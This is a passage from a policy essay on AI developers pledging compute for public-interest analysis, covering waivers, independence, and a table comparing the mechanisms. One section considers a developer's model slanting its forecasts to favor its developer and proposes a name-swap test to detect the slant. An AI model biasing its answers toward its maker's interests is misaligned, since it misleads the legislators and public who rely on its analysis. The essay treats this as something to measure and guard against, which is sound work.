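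Some proposals would include China. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) describes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit AI training and track chips to verify the limits. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* proposes placing inspectors from both countries inside AI companies, with read-only access to their code, messages and records of compute use. AI Futures Project also wants international limits to replace American ones as early as possible.

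All three are proposals for slowing AI, and none would reserve compute for public-interest analysis. Inspectors with that access could also check a compute share, but they couldn't make the analysis independent. For example, a Chinese developer might give its full 5% to state agencies that never publish criticism of the state.

### The objection that joint rules protect the leaders

The Straits Times reported that Aidan Gomez, chief executive of the Canadian developer Cohere, accused the dominant American companies of forming a "cartel" under the guise of safety. Stokel-Walker (2026) points out in *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* that the big American companies are warning of danger just as cheaper Chinese open-weight models threaten their business.

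A percentage pledge takes the same fraction of compute from every company, but it burdens smaller developers more because the cost of proving compliance is not proportional to size. An audit that costs $10 million a year is trivial for OpenAI, but for a developer that spends $200 million on compute, it equals 5% of that spending, as much as the pledged share. Free access can also help the leading companies win customers, since analysts who learn to use one company's models may want to keep using them.

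Exempting small developers would answer the objection about cost, and letting the beneficiary choose among suppliers would reduce the advantage to leading developers. Neither change would weaken the pledge much, because most of the compute is in a few large fleets.

The best evidence on how competition affects pledges would come from a quarter in which a developer with an audited pledge fell behind a rival without one. If that developer kept delivering the compute it had pledged, small pledges wouldn't need joint rules. If several developers instead stopped delivering, one after another, the argument for a legal minimum would be much stronger.

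### Who can suspend the duty

Almost every duty has someone who can waive it, and a developer under pressure from rivals will lobby that person. The public most needs analysis in an emergency, which is also when a waiver may sound reasonable.

Some grounds for a waiver are legitimate, since a power failure may take chips offline or a model may turn out to be dangerous. Tech Policy Press' *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (2026) describes how White House officials at first demanded that Anthropic guarantee nobody could get around its models' safeguards, which security experts said might be impossible. After two weeks of negotiation, the Commerce Department restored one model to about 100 vetted companies, agencies and laboratories, and four days later it lifted all the controls. If a government withdraws a model that the budget office uses, the pledge should apply to the previous model rather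 than lapse.

An election can change how freely officials grant waivers. American refiners must blend a set share of renewable fuel into petrol and diesel, but small refineries can ask the Environmental Protection Agency for a hardship exemption. The agency granted seven exemptions for 2015. The blending requirement stayed in the rules, but under a new administration the agency granted about 35 exemptions for 2017 and kept the refineries' names confidential.

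A duty can also end because nobody renews it. The Senate bill takes its approach from a 2015 law that protects companies when they share information about cyberattacks. DiMolfetta (2026) reported in *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization* that those protections were in force only under a stopgap due to expire on 11 December 2026. A compute law should continue unless legislators vote to end it. Federal law could also override a state's compute requirement. According to Tech Policy Press, a federal draft would have overridden state laws on AI model development for three years, which might have included a state compute share.

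These clauses would make a suspension costly or public:

- Parliament must approve any suspension in a recorded vote. A minister may act alone for at most 72 hours.
- The government publishes its reasons, and the number of chip-hours involved, before the suspension begins.
- Each suspension ends after 14 days unless parliament votes again.
- The developer repays every suspended hour within 90 days, plus 25%. For 50,000 H100-equivalents, a full 14 days would add up to 16.8 million hours, so it would owe 21 million.
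- The freed chips may serve only the emergency that justified the suspension, and otherwise stay idle.

The last clause probably matters most, because a developer that can't use the freed chips for its own research has little reason to ask for a waiver. An auditor would have to check where the chips went. Any chips left idle would be wasted, but the time limit keeps that waste small.

In a contract, the beneficiary can waive its rights. Giving several beneficiaries a veto over any waiver makes one harder to obtain. If each of five has a 40% chance of giving in to pressure, the chance that all five would is about 1%, provided they decide independently. They might not, because one finance ministry could threaten all their budgets at once.

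The test of such clauses would be how often a new government suspends the duty in its first two years and whether the developer makes up the missed hours on time. If ministers rarely used the published waiver procedure and the developer made up all the hours, a legal minimum could be almost as reliable as custody. If waivers were frequent or secret, the case for a custodian outside the government's control would be stronger.

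### Who chooses the questions and publishes the answers

Compute that arrives on time is of little use if the supplier decides what the office may study. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, raises a similar problem about evaluators embedded in AI companies. Evaluators paid by a company's backers depend on people with a stake in the company, and those who earn a fifth of what the staff beside them earn will eventually apply for jobs at the company.

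A budget office is better placed, since parliament pays its staff, but its analysts might also hope to join a developer that advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000. A one-year ban on moving to a supplier would help, though it could make recruitment harder.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* found that developers' safety frameworks sometimes lack independent audits. Companies disagree about the remedy. Pielemeier and colleagues report that Anthropic has proposed assigning assessors at random, while Google prefers established audit firms that would at first check whether a company had followed its own procedures. Random assignment would also suit public-interest analysis. The office could choose the questions and randomly select which developer's model answers each one, excluding any developer with a direct stake in the answer.

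The government may dislike an answer as much as the developer does. To make suppression visible, the office could publish each question and a due date before the work starts. The developer would get five days to point out factual errors and trade secrets, but no veto. For confidential work, the office could publish a digital fingerprint of the finished answer and release the text after the vote, so anyone could check that nobody had altered it. If the beneficiaries included bodies outside the national government, such as a regional parliament or a group of universities, people could take an unwelcome question to one of those instead.

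### Asking a developer's model about the developer

Suppose parliament wants to know whether making AI developers liable for accidents would slow investment. A model might favor its developer because someone trained it to, or because its training data included years of the company's arguments. If the model runs on the developer's servers, the company may also be able to read the office's questions before parliament sees the answers.

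The office could measure the first problem by asking the model about the same facts twice, once with the developer's name and once with a rival's. Suppose it did this for 400 questions, and the differences between paired forecasts had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. The average difference would then have a standard error of 0.5 points (10 ÷ √400), so a bias of two points would be clear. But the model might recognize its developer from other details, or favor it only on a few important questions that the test left out.

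Using models from several companies helps when the companies' interests conflict, as in a dispute between two developers. It helps much less with questions about liability or an AI tax, where the whole industry may want the same answer. On those questions, human analysts should check the assumptions themselves and give more weight to models whose past forecasts on similar policies were accurate. A custodian that runs the model on its own chips can keep the questions private, but it can't remove a bias already in the weights.

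A report that damaged the interests of a developer supplying compute would seriously test the arrangement's independence. The arrangement would pass if the office published the report on the due date and the developer delivered all the compute it had pledged for the next quarter. A name-swap test that found no bias would also support using that developer's model, but only for the kinds of question tested.

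### The mechanisms compared

The last column names the strongest precedent for each mechanism. None of these precedents involved compute for public-interest analysis.

| Mechanism | Speed | If rivals give nothing | Who can waive it | Independence | Strongest precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public promise | Slow to expose a breach, no power to restore | Small shares may hold | The developer | Developer usually picks users and questions | White House commitments of 2023 |
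| Audited reports | Weeks to expose a breach, no power to restore | Developer can stop reporting | The developer, unless a law requires reports | Depends on who pays the auditor and grants access | Acid Rain Program |
| Legal minimum | Months | Binds domestic rivals, but not Chinese ones | Legislature, and officials if the law lets them | Good if the law names outside beneficiaries | Minimum share for health insurers |
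| Contract | About four months | Duty remains, but so does the temptation | The beneficiary | Good if the office may publish without consent | EU suit against AstraZeneca |
| Charter or agreement with an attorney general | More than a year | Directors may put the company's survival first | Shareholders or the attorney general | Weak if company directors choose the work | OpenAI's undertakings of 2025 |
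| Custodian with its own chips | No interruption to the chips | Holds for chips already delivered | Trustees, within the founding document | Strong on questions, weaker if one developer supplies the model | Germany's oil stockholding agency |
| Government contract or licence condition | Two to three months, if officials act | Holds only while the government's business is worth more than the chips | Officials or the president | Weak when the analysis concerns the government | Civil Reserve Air Fleet |
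| Money or equity | Days in a calm market, months in a shortage | Easier to keep, but buys less compute in a race | The fund's owner or trustees | Strong if trustees are independent, since the office can switch models | OpenAI Foundation's stake |
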